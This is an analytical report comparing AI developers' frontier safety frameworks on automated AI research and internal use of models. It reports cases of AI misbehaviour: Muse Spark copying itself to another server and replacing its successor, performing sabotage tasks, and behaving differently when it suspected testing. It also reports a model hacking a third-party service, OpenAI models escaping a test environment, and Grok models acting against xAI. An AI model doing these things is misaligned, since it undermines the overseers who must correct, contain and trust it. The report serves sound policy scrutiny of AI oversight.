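The standard of a senior research engineer is a good one for this purpose because it concerns work that would speed up Meta's research. It is also far easier to recognise than OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent", and Meta would reach it sooner. But it has no list of tasks or pass mark, so two evaluators could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had met it.

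Meta's test for acceleration is more precise. In each of several fields, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge and completing tasks as an agent, the model must saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks within six months of their release, and must do so within an 18-month period. (A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show differences in ability.) Meta gives four fields as examples, which would mean at least eight benchmarks.

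This test is easier to check than OpenAI's fivefold speed test, because release dates and scores are mostly public. But its result depends on how hard the benchmarks are. If their designers respond to faster progress by writing much harder questions, saturation takes longer, which hides the acceleration. The test also can't show that the model under assessment caused the acceleration. A company catching up with its rivals might saturate eight new benchmarks using methods invented elsewhere. A model that was transforming Meta's research might also be poor at one of the chosen fields.

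### High or Critical?

The research model in the test case, which can do most of a research engineer's work, would pass the checkpoint easily. It would probably pass the enhanced evaluation as well, though Meta could argue that a senior engineer also decides which problems are worth working on. The next step is the rating, for which Meta gives no criteria specific to research.

Meta's general definitions leave unclear whether a model that is dangerous when used internally would be Critical or High. A model is Critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and High if its deployment could. Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before deployment. Using thousands of copies of a finished model to write code for the next one is none of these, which suggests High.

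The purpose of the definitions suggests that a model whose whole effect is internal should count as Critical. Meta worries that research will advance faster than testing, which would happen inside the company before any release. Its section on chemical and biological weapons defines a Critical model partly as one that could contribute to a scenario "even before full model deployment", including through "internal usage". If that reasoning holds for a model that helps make weapons, it should also hold for one that has only internal effects.

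The rating would make some practical difference. At Critical, Meta would have to meet its conditions before developing the model further, and it counts the "buildout of scaffolding" as development. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work as an agent, so until then engineers could not keep extending what the copies could do. Meta would not have to stop training a successor at either level, because the conditions apply to the model that reached the threshold, and Meta would assess the successor separately.

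### Whether "deployment" includes internal use

At both High and Critical, Meta may deploy a model only after it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Its glossary lists five kinds of deployment:

- **Internal deployment:** only Meta's personnel can use the model.
- **Limited deployment:** a few vetted outsiders get the final version.
- **Controlled deployment:** a small percentage of product users get it before everyone else.
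- **Closed release:** Meta offers the model widely in its products without giving out the weights.
- **Open release:** anyone can download the weights.

Under this glossary's definitions, the rule bars Meta's staff from running the thousands of copies until the safeguards work, which would be a real condition on internal use. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires only security controls when a model is rated High in self-improvement.

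But Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every kind of deployment. It gives the special rules for controlled deployments as an example and doesn't name any others. Several passages suggest that some requirements don't cover internal deployment. If a model is rated High for chemical or biological weapons, Meta will not deploy it "externally" without strong evidence that its safeguards hold. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before certain controlled deployments, but not before internal ones. When it tests hacking skills, it assesses the base model for internal deployment and adds scaffolding and tools only for products and outside developers. This is backwards, because Meta's own engineers are likely to have the best tools.

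The 2025 version had a similar ambiguity. Its glossary treated internal deployment as a form of release, which would have made "Do not release" a ban on internal use, but elsewhere Meta said only that it would not release a High model externally.

For loss of control, the broad reading has more support. Meta does not limit that section to external deployment, and it says that these risks may be about as likely in any type of deployment, "including internal deployment". One could reasonably argue that the research model's safeguards must therefore be in place before Meta deploys it internally. Meta could respond that, according to its glossary, some requirements do not apply.

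Even if Meta accepted the broad reading, it isn't clear what safeguards it would need. Refusal training can stop a model from helping with a weapon, but if the danger is that research outpaces testing, the remedies are faster testing or slower research. In the near term, Meta plans to extend its detection systems, write safety cases before models reach the enhanced thresholds, keep models easy to monitor, and track how autonomous research affects the pace of progress. Tracking would be valuable, since few companies have promised it, but it wouldn't by itself slow the research.

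Meta has noted that faster AI progress could also speed up evaluation and defence. It might therefore argue that some of the copies were part of the safeguard because they were building better tests. This argument has some merit, but the testers would then be relying on the model they were supposed to be checking.

### The internal-use risk report

Meta says it will regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use. "As appropriate", it will send the "relevant authorities" a summary in an internal-use risk report. It plans to draw its evidence mainly from monitoring and from evaluations designed around the dangers of internal deployment. Meta will also provide expedited updates if it sees an "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in relevant capabilities. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for the reports.

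Meta doesn't name the authorities. In California, SB 53 requires Meta to send the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, whether or not Meta considers it appropriate. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so it has not taken on the Code's more detailed duty to tell the European AI Office how it uses its models to develop other models.

The expedited updates are the most useful part of this for AI research. A regulator waiting for a quarterly summary could miss most of an acceleration that Meta could see within weeks. However, "unprecedentedly" sets a high threshold, which becomes harder to meet as fast progress becomes normal.

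Meta publishes a preparedness report with each closed or open release of a frontier model, setting out its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It does not have to publish one for internal deployment. A report on a released model should include evidence of risks seen during earlier internal use, but unless Meta chooses to publish at another time, outsiders may learn of those risks only after the model is released. If Meta kept the research model in the test case to itself, the framework would not require it to tell the public that the model existed.

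This timing matches SB 53's rule on transparency reports. It fits a system designed to justify release decisions to users, but it suits AI research badly because a model could do most of its work on a successor before any report was due.

### What Meta's 2026 reports found

Meta rated loss of control as moderate or lower in all three reports it published between April and July 2026. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covered the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July, covered an improved version that outside developers could also use and connect to their own tools.

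| Test | Meta's reference point | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified Hard: software tasks that take people more than an hour | About 50% solved | 42.9% | 57.1% (24 of 42) |
| MLE-Bench: 30 machine-learning competitions | A medal in 60% | 15.8% | Not in the main scorecard |
| AIRS-Bench: 20 research tasks from published papers | Best published human result | Better on 5 tasks | Better on 7 tasks |
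| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions by an agent under pressure | No more than 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

In April, the case for a low rating was fairly strong. Muse Spark fell short in software engineering and well short in machine learning. It also stopped early, using on average less than four of the 24 hours Meta allowed for each competition. On AIRS-Bench, which requires a model to go from an idea through experiments to a result without any starting code, it sometimes beat the best human work, but not reliably.

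In July, Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly passed the software test, and Meta moved on to enhanced evaluations. Meta was cautious in one way, because the test was easier to pass than the framework's checkpoint. The checkpoint requires consistent success on tasks of more than two hours, whereas the benchmark uses tasks of more than one hour, and Meta counted a task as solved if the model managed it at least once.

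The enhanced evaluations were less convincing. Meta ran newer coding benchmarks and tests of longer tasks, reran AIRS-Bench, and concluded that the model could not reliably carry out key parts of AI research over a sustained period. It did not report results for either of the two tests in its framework, which are performance on work representative of a senior research engineer at Meta and how quickly new benchmarks are being saturated. Part of its argument was that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. That is weak evidence of whether it had reached a fixed level of ability, since the rival models might have been past that level too. The AIRS-Bench results are better evidence and do support the rating, because a model that beats the experts on 7 of 20 tasks is not yet a dependable researcher.

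A third model shows how far the ratings depend on release plans. Muse Spark Contemplating coordinates several agents to work on one hard problem. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta ruled out any acceleration of AI development because it was releasing the model as a chat interface, where extra reasoning should not make it a more capable agent. That argument is fair for the public but doesn't apply to Meta's engineers, who could presumably connect the same system to code and computers. Meta did not assess that possibility in the report.

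The results on behaviour also leave room for doubt. Agentic Misalignment tests whether a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to pursue its goal or avoid being replaced. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum. Muse Spark scored just below that, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The apparent improvement to 1.1% in July is hard to interpret because Muse Spark 1.1's output included remarks that it was probably being tested in about 79% of runs. Meta found statistically significant differences between runs with and without such remarks.

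Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had seen the same problem in April, when Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. In a simulated company where Apollo gave it strong reasons to protect its assigned goal, Muse Spark often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor. When Apollo instructed it to sabotage AI research, it completed several short tasks, such as training another model to behave maliciously. Meta published these results but left them out of the rating because it considered the methods not yet robust enough and the scenarios artificial. Leaving them out is defensible for a chat assistant, but if a model works on Meta's own training code, sabotage is among the first risks a reader would want the rating to cover.

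Monitoring is the strongest part of Meta's case. In one set of tests, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without alerting a monitor. When the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, the April model succeeded less than 2% of the time and the July model 6.8%. Both rates are far below the 60% at which Meta would become concerned, though the rate rose from April to July.

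### The August break-in and newer models

Four weeks after the July report, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Pearl's *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?* (2026) reports that The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular, an outside testing company, had accidentally given the model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service.

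The model did not break out of its environment, so this is weaker evidence of lost control than OpenAI's incident in July. But it does show a gap in Meta's ratings. Meta lists losing the ability to contain a model as an "emerging" danger, which it studies but has not yet given a threshold. A model's loss-of-control rating therefore would not change just because the model escaped and copied its weights elsewhere. Meta promises to update a preparedness report after a "major incident" but does not define the term.

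The July results now describe an older generation of models. In October, Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models, which help agents remember details, work through complex tasks, and support coding and research (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). The checkpoint and the enhanced evaluation are meant to measure these skills.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that advancing models could eventually escape human control and called for urgent action on safety (Sunil, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer supervises testing, helps assign each model's rating and approves its deployment. If a future Muse model could do a senior engineer's research, Wang would therefore have a large say in whether to rate it High or Critical, and in whether the deployment rules covered use by Meta's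 own staff.

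## xAI: benchmarks, acceptable risk and no threshold for AI research

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. In its first framework, a draft from February 2025, it suggested numerical limits on how dishonest or power-seeking a model could be before wide use inside or outside the company. By June 2026 xAI had removed every number and promised instead to develop, release or use a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. None of its frameworks has a threshold for AI research, although the company now tests its models for that skill and advertises the results. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

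### Four versions in sixteen months

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* came out in February 2025, and a second copy ten days later kept the same limits for loss of control. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) replaced the draft on 20 August. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dates from 30 June 2026.

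| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits for loss of control | Examples only: lying on the MASK benchmark below 50%, and four limits on the model's values | Dishonesty on MASK below 1 in 2 | The same | None |
| What happens if a model is over the limit | Its safeguards are inadequate for "broad internal or external deployment" | It fails xAI's criterion for deployment | The same | No limit to cross |
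| Internal use | Adequate safeguards first, if the use is broad | Only as a statistic that xAI may publish | A review before "extensive rollout" | Only if the risks are acceptable |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | xAI "would" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it |
| Threshold for AI research | None | None | None | None |

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question in a setting that rewards a false answer, find out separately what the model believes, and count the answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

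The draft's other four limits concerned a model's values. For two of them, xAI would measure how closely a model's preferences tracked gains in power, on a scale from −1 to 1. The example limit for coercive power was below 0, so a model would have to prefer, on balance, outcomes that gave it less power to coerce. The limit for other kinds of power was 0.5, which allows a moderate preference for power, and xAI suggested the same figure for a model's preference for spreading AIs like itself. The last limit required a corrigibility score above 0.2 and was meant to catch models that would protect their values from being changed.

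These limits suited internal use fairly well, because a power-seeking model is dangerous wherever it runs. xAI wrote that it intended to have adequate safeguards before broad internal deployment, and that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model stayed within the limits. Under these two statements, xAI would have kept a power-seeking model away from most of its own staff.

But xAI had not settled on any of the figures, and the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 4, which xAI says began training around September 2024. Grok 4.1 is the only model with a start date listed by xAI that began training while the draft was current, and xAI replaced the draft about three months later. The draft's condition on internal use may therefore never have applied to a finished model.

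xAI had planned to publish an updated version within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted at the time.

### The honesty limit in practice

In August 2025 xAI dropped its limits on values but kept the one on honesty and made it a firm number. Its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" included a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI also stopped mentioning internal deployment.

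A limit of 50% is lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half the cases and still pass. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9%, above the limit, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) rated the model's risk of loss of control as low, partly because it was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses. xAI also argued that the MASK result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch wondered what account of loss of control would leave out agentic coding. The objection is a good one, because an agent that can edit code and run commands has far more ways to escape oversight than a chatbot does, and software engineering is also most of what the research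 model in the test case would be doing.

xAI could defend the release under its own text. In the August framework it said that the benefits of a release might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". With that exception, the company's only number for loss of control was closer to a guideline than a limit.

Later models scored better, though xAI also changed the test.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
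|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning; 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% (revised test) | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% (revised test) | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for customers, and those for Grok 4 and 4.20 come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). In the revised test, xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, but it means the fall from 27% to under 1% is not due only to greater honesty.

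### Why an honesty score does not measure research ability

Suppose xAI runs MASK on two models: an old chatbot that can't write a working program, and a newer model that can design an experiment, write the training code, run it overnight and use the results to improve the next model. If neither lies under pressure, both score 0% for dishonesty and pass easily, although only the second could speed up AI research.

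A third model might be as weak as the first but lie 60% of the time. It would fail even though it couldn't improve an AI system at all.

xAI's own results show the two qualities moving separately. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, dishonesty fell from 43% to 27%, while success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 43% to 53%. Measured by MASK, the more capable model was further from the danger line. A developer that watched only this number could see a steadily improving safety record while its models came to do more and more of its research.

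AI Lab Watch went further, arguing in its newsletter that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is a little harsh. People overseeing thousands of agents running experiments depend on honest reports, so a model that lies when lying is convenient is a bad choice for the job. But an agent can also hide a change in the code without being asked a question, and MASK wouldn't detect that.

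### xAI's case for measuring behaviour

xAI has given reasons for its approach. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the frameworks start from the observation that different disasters depend on different model behaviours. Better hacking skills make a rogue AI more dangerous, for example, but barely change the risk of a biological attack. So xAI measures individual behaviours and sorts them into three groups:

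- **Abuse potential:** how easily users can talk the model out of its safeguards.
- **Concerning propensities:** what the model tends to do, such as deceive or flatter people.
- **Dual-use capabilities:** skills with both harmless and harmful uses, such as hacking.

xAI assesses the risk of loss of control mainly by a model's propensities. Since August 2025 it has called the exact scenarios for losing control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and it argues that many of them would require skills it already tracks. For example, a model that copied itself across servers to avoid shutdown would need to be good at hacking.

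This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing at the details of a catastrophe, and Meta also declines to guess. But fast AI research requires neither hacking nor deceit. A perfectly honest and obedient model could speed up xAI's work until its staff could no longer test each new system properly, and the propensity tests would not detect this. Research skill would fit into the dual-use group, but xAI hasn't put it there.

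The scenarios are also less speculative than when xAI first described them that way. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, within weeks of xAI repeating that description.

In 2025 xAI also cited public scrutiny as a safeguard. Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can see and criticise its answers, and xAI said this helped it find risks faster. That may work for a public chatbot, but it offers no protection against a model working in a private codebase.

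### December's sentence on internal use

The December 2025 framework kept both numbers and added one sentence about internal use: "we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". That sentence closely matches what large developers must describe under SB 53, and xAI said the framework complied with that law.

The sentence requires a review but doesn't specify what result would prevent the rollout. xAI also doesn't define "extensive", so if ten engineers used a model for a month and then a thousand did, the review could come at any point before the thousand started. The dishonesty limit was a criterion for "system deployment", but xAI never said whether that included internal use, so it's unclear whether exceeding the limit would have prevented the rollout.

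xAI also said in every version before June 2026 that it might publish the share of its code that its models wrote, or other measures of "AI research and development automation". This is the only place where those versions mention automated AI research. A company that published such figures regularly would give outsiders an early sign of acceleration. But xAI didn't commit to publishing them or attach a response to any level, and in June 2026 it dropped the section that contained the idea.

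### June 2026: no numbers, and a much wider promise

xAI removed both numerical limits and the names of the benchmarks in June 2026. It now says it uses "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control and regularly checks whether they are good enough.

A sentence modelled on the EU's Code of Practice replaces them. xAI will develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the company judges the risks acceptable. Under the Code, "use" includes a signatory's own use of a model, so the sentence is most naturally read as covering internal use.

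On that reading, xAI's broadest commitment so far is to stop training, release and internal use if a risk is unacceptable. Neither the draft nor OpenAI's halt clause clearly covers all three. xAI also dropped the old exception for benefits from its rules on accepting risk.

"Acceptable" has no fixed meaning. xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds a safety margin and reviews "risk tiers" for each category, but it doesn't describe the tiers. In December an outsider who saw a score of 60% on MASK could say that a model had failed xAI's criterion. From July they would have to show that xAI's judgement was unreasonable, using evidence that xAI holds. California's Attorney General would face the same problem in enforcing the framework.

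If a risk is unacceptable, xAI promises to take "appropriate measures" before proceeding. Its examples are limiting features to trusted partners, offering different features to different kinds of customer, and reassessing the risk. The first two restrict outsiders, so only the third clearly applies to a model used internally.

### When the tests have to happen

xAI says that it makes these evaluations before the "wider deployment" of its models, and that they are a precondition for public release. Read together with the main promise, this leaves a gap: xAI may use a model only if the risks are acceptable, but has to evaluate them only before the model goes into wider use. A research team could work with a new model for weeks in between.

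Other parts of the framework narrow the gap. xAI applies its risk process "as appropriate" during and after training, and may run a smaller evaluation if a model's use or integration into the company's systems materially increases risk. It will also fully assess its frontier models at least once a year. But a model that stayed inside the company could become obsolete before its annual assessment was due. Musk said in June that SpaceX planned to release a model trained entirely from scratch every month for the rest of 2026, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*.

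Grok 4.5 shows how the stages overlap. On 28 June 2026 Musk announced that it was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla (Free Press Journal, *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*). The new framework took effect two days later, and the company released the model to the public on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Staff at both companies therefore had access at least ten days before customers did. xAI's framework doesn't make clear whether this counted as "wider deployment". Tesla is a separate company, so part of the test was arguably already external.

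The June text also omits December's sentence about oversight evasion, although SB 53 still requires xAI to cover that risk. xAI's general process for loss of control doesn't mention internal use by name, which would weaken any argument from xAI that the process covers the risk.

### A shutdown clause that says "may"

In the draft, xAI said it "would" temporarily shut down a system if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. It listed this among several steps it would "potentially" take, so the commitment was already weak. Since August 2025, xAI has said that it "may" do so, which adds no commitment, because any company may shut down its own system.

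One change in June 2026 goes the other way. The clause now applies when continued running would raise the likelihood of "a risk", even if that risk is not catastrophic, so xAI would have to show less before using it. The framework also lists employee reports as one way to discover incidents, which is especially valuable for internal use.

### What the model cards report

None of this mattered much for AI research while Grok was mediocre at engineering. In April 2026 some xAI staff preferred rival models such as Anthropic's Claude for coding, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Rival models can also speed up a company's research, even though its own framework doesn't cover them.

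The Grok 4.20 card from that month says that xAI evaluated the model's safety throughout training and gave outside testers an early version. It doesn't say what the model had to pass before staff could use it. The tests for loss of control covered deception, flattery, overconfidence and behaviour in staged scenarios, but not skill at AI research.

The most relevant result for internal use is that Grok 4.20 acted against xAI in 4% of scenarios designed to provoke sabotage, down from 12% for Grok 4. In these extreme scenarios, the model saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for, so the 4% rate doesn't apply to ordinary tasks. When testers asked what it would do without duties or constraints, the model expressed a desire to modify itself and increase its intelligence. xAI recorded this alongside its audit of the model's behaviour but didn't test how well the model could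 do it.

By summer xAI was testing its models' ability to automate AI research and presenting it as a selling point. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section called "R&D Enablement", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says the aim is to measure how far a model can automate the training and evaluation of "new versions of itself". The company expects progress in this area to improve its models' other abilities, a feedback loop that other developers treat as a danger.

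| Internal benchmark | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS Eval | The daily work of xAI's engineers, such as debugging training systems and creating new tests | 57.1% | 61.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 55.8% |
| InferenceEval | Change the code that runs xAI's models for users | 41.3% | 46.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 44.1% |
| KernelBenchInternal | Write faster low-level code for AI chips | 29.7% | 37.2% | Claude Opus 5, 48.1% |

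MTS Eval seems to have only 29 tasks, so small differences in score mean little, and the gain from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 is worth about one task. Still, the tests concern real research work at xAI. The company has no threshold for such work. Meta has a standard for it but has not published any tasks to test it with.

The company also described a trial in its own codebase, in which it asked an earlier version of Grok 4.6 to make the model's chat service run faster. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements, discarded those that made no measurable difference overall, and submitted seven changes. Three are now live, and together they raised the speed of reading prompts by 3.1% and of writing answers by 1.5%.

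Those gains are modest, and serving a model faster doesn't make it better. But the trial is a documented example of the kind of internal use in the test case, and the card doesn't mention any safety test that the earlier version had to pass first. The card's results are for the final version unless it states otherwise. Under the heading of behaviour, it includes only tests of honesty and flattery, with no sabotage audit like the one for Grok 4.20.

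The card says that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the June framework states none. The draft gave 15% as an example threshold for one virology test, and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on that test without safeguards, so the card must refer to a different threshold. xAI may have a fuller version of the framework that it hasn't published.

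### Could the research model keep running?

Under the February 2025 draft, xAI would have checked the model's honesty and values before running thousands of copies. An honest model that did not value power would have passed. Under the August version, xAI could have started running the copies immediately. The December version would have required a review of whether the copies might evade oversight, but it did not state a standard for passing.

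Under the June 2026 version, xAI would have to stop the copies and any further training of the model if it judged the risk unacceptable. But automated AI research isn't among the framework's four risk areas, which are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code that xAI signed lists automated AI research as a source of systemic risk, and xAI says it may assess other risks, so it could add the subject without amending the framework. Until it does, someone at xAI would have to argue that an honest, well-behaved and commercially valuable model threatened human control because it worked too fast, and the framework has no numerical threshold to support that argument.

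## Microsoft and Amazon: two thresholds for automated AI research with different consequences

Unlike xAI, Microsoft and Amazon both set a threshold for AI research, with full automation as the top level. Microsoft promises to pause development as well as deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Amazon promises only that it won't deploy the model, by which it seems to mean public release. Neither company has a rule for using a model internally. Microsoft also has a lower level that a very good programming model could reach, so its safeguards would start much earlier than Amazon's.

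Both companies published their frameworks in February 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same name as OpenAI's later document. Amazon does not appear to have published a new version of its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), although it promised to revisit the framework at least once a year.

### The two definitions

Microsoft calls the capability "advanced autonomy", which means completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Its four levels are the same in both versions.

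| Level | What the model can do | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour | Its ordinary rules on responsible AI |
| Medium | Software work worth a few hours, with human help when errors become complex or conditions change | The same |
| High | Several days' worth of general work, recovering from complex errors alone; or the "vast majority" of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards before deployment |
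| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, with a major acceleration | The same as at High, with tighter security |

The best public models are arguably at High already. METR found that they can complete 27-hour tasks half the time, and 27 hours is more than three working days. Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed, so evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether half the time is enough.

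Amazon has a single threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it by "replacing human researchers and fully automating" the work of creating and deploying severely dangerous frontier models. Read literally, this means the model must handle every stage, including deployment, without human researchers, and the models it produces must be severely dangerous. A company that kept one person to approve each training run could say it had not fully automated the work.

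The condition about dangerous results narrows the threshold further. Amazon's examples of severe risk are better weapons and better hacking methods. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the model could carry out research aimed at building systems that pose such risks. Under that approach, a model that automated ordinary AI research, with nobody aiming at weapons, might not meet the threshold, even if the models it produced turned out to be dangerous.

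OpenAI also puts full automation at its Critical level, but it accepts a sustained fivefold speed-up as a sign that a model has reached that level. Microsoft mentions acceleration but gives no figure, and Amazon has no test of speed.

### How much automation falls below the threshold

If models do 90% of the labour in AI research almost instantly, staff can spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so the company gets through ten times as much work. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so discovery becomes about 3.2 times as fast.

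| Share of research labour done by models | Work completed, compared with no automation | Rate of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 96% | 25 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times |

Every row still involves human researchers, so a model could reach the last row without crossing Amazon's threshold. It would also fall short of Microsoft's Critical level, though it would almost certainly reach High. At 96%, discovery alone would run at about the pace OpenAI treats as a sign of a Critical model.

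These figures are upper estimates because they assume that people spend no time checking what the models produce. In practice, checking could take up much of the time saved. But the largest gains come in the last few per cent before full automation, so a company that waits for full automation before adding safeguards could go through most of the acceleration without them.

### The two consequence clauses

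| | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | A model meets a threshold and safeguards do not appropriately reduce the risk |
| What the company promises | "we will pause development and deployment" | "we will not deploy the model" |
| Further training | Paused | No restriction |
| The company's own use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
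| When the restriction ends | When "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk" | When Amazon has identified and implemented additional safeguards |

Microsoft's promise to pause can apply below its Critical level. The company aims to reduce every risk to low or medium, so a model that stayed at High after safeguards should trigger the pause. OpenAI's halt clause applies only at Critical, and OpenAI can satisfy it by specifying safeguards, while Microsoft re-evaluates the model after applying safeguards. Microsoft repeated its promise in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies describe how they manage AI risks.

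The target of Low or Medium is hard to apply to autonomy, though. Refusal training can lower a model's weapons rating because the model stops giving dangerous help, but monitoring a programming model doesn't make it worse at programming. To get an expert coding model down to Medium, Microsoft would have to remove the skill that made it worth building, so on a strict reading it could never deploy a model rated High in autonomy.

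Microsoft could avoid this through its "holistic risk assessment", which may take account of protections outside the model and considers how much the model adds to existing tools, including models with downloadable weights. Microsoft could therefore decide that a model with expert coding ability posed little extra risk because similar ones were already available. That reasoning would make sense for a product that customers could get elsewhere. But it is also the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, and it barely addresses what happens when a company runs thousands of copies on its own research.

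Amazon tests its models during training as well as before deployment, but says nothing about slowing training if the results are bad. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues write that crossing a threshold leads to additional safeguards or "a pause in deployment". Amazon presents its framework as consistent with the Seoul commitments, but the framework includes their promise about deployment and omits the one about development.

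The safeguards Amazon lists, such as input and output filters and training the model to resist malicious customers, also fit this threshold poorly. They are meant to stop people from eliciting a dangerous capability, but with automated AI research, Amazon's own staff would be eliciting it as part of their jobs.

### Whether "deployment" covers the company's own use

Amazon fairly clearly uses "deploy" to mean public release. It says a model over the threshold will not be "publicly deployed" without safeguards, and later that models may not be "publicly released" without them. Where it writes only "deploy", the context is a product launch.

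Microsoft doesn't define "deployment", and its text supports both including and excluding internal use. It refers to the range of models "being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which distinguishes use from deployment. Most of its deployment safeguards, such as documentation and phased release, concern customers. But it defines loss of control as a model becoming impossible to direct, modify or shut down "when deployed". If internal use weren't deployment, an agent that escaped control inside Microsoft would fall outside that definition, which can't be what the company intended. Overall, the wording better fits the narrow reading, which excludes internal use, but Microsoft could settle the question with a one-sentence definition.

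Microsoft's security rules do apply inside the company. At High, Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. At Critical, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations, extra logging and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. These measures would make theft much harder, but, as at Meta, engineers could still run many copies of a model through an internal service without handling the weights.

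### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft revised its framework to take account of the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, all of which address internal use. The revised framework still didn't mention internal use, but several of the changes would affect an internal model.

The first version of Microsoft's framework, from 2025, covered any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second version covers models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This brings in more of the models Microsoft sells, because the EU's threshold is only 10²⁵ operations. But it may not cover a research model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and kept inside the company. Such a model is too small for the American laws, and it is doubtful whether the EU's duties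 apply to a model that never goes on the market. Under the 2025 version, Microsoft would have tested this model if the team had been aiming for frontier capabilities.

Microsoft also repeats its most thorough tests less often. In 2025 it promised a "deeper capability assessment" at least every six months. Since 2026 it repeats one only after a material change to "the deployed model's risk profile", a condition that may not cover models used only by its staff. It kept a lighter round of benchmark tests every six months, partly to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, and added another round after post-training.

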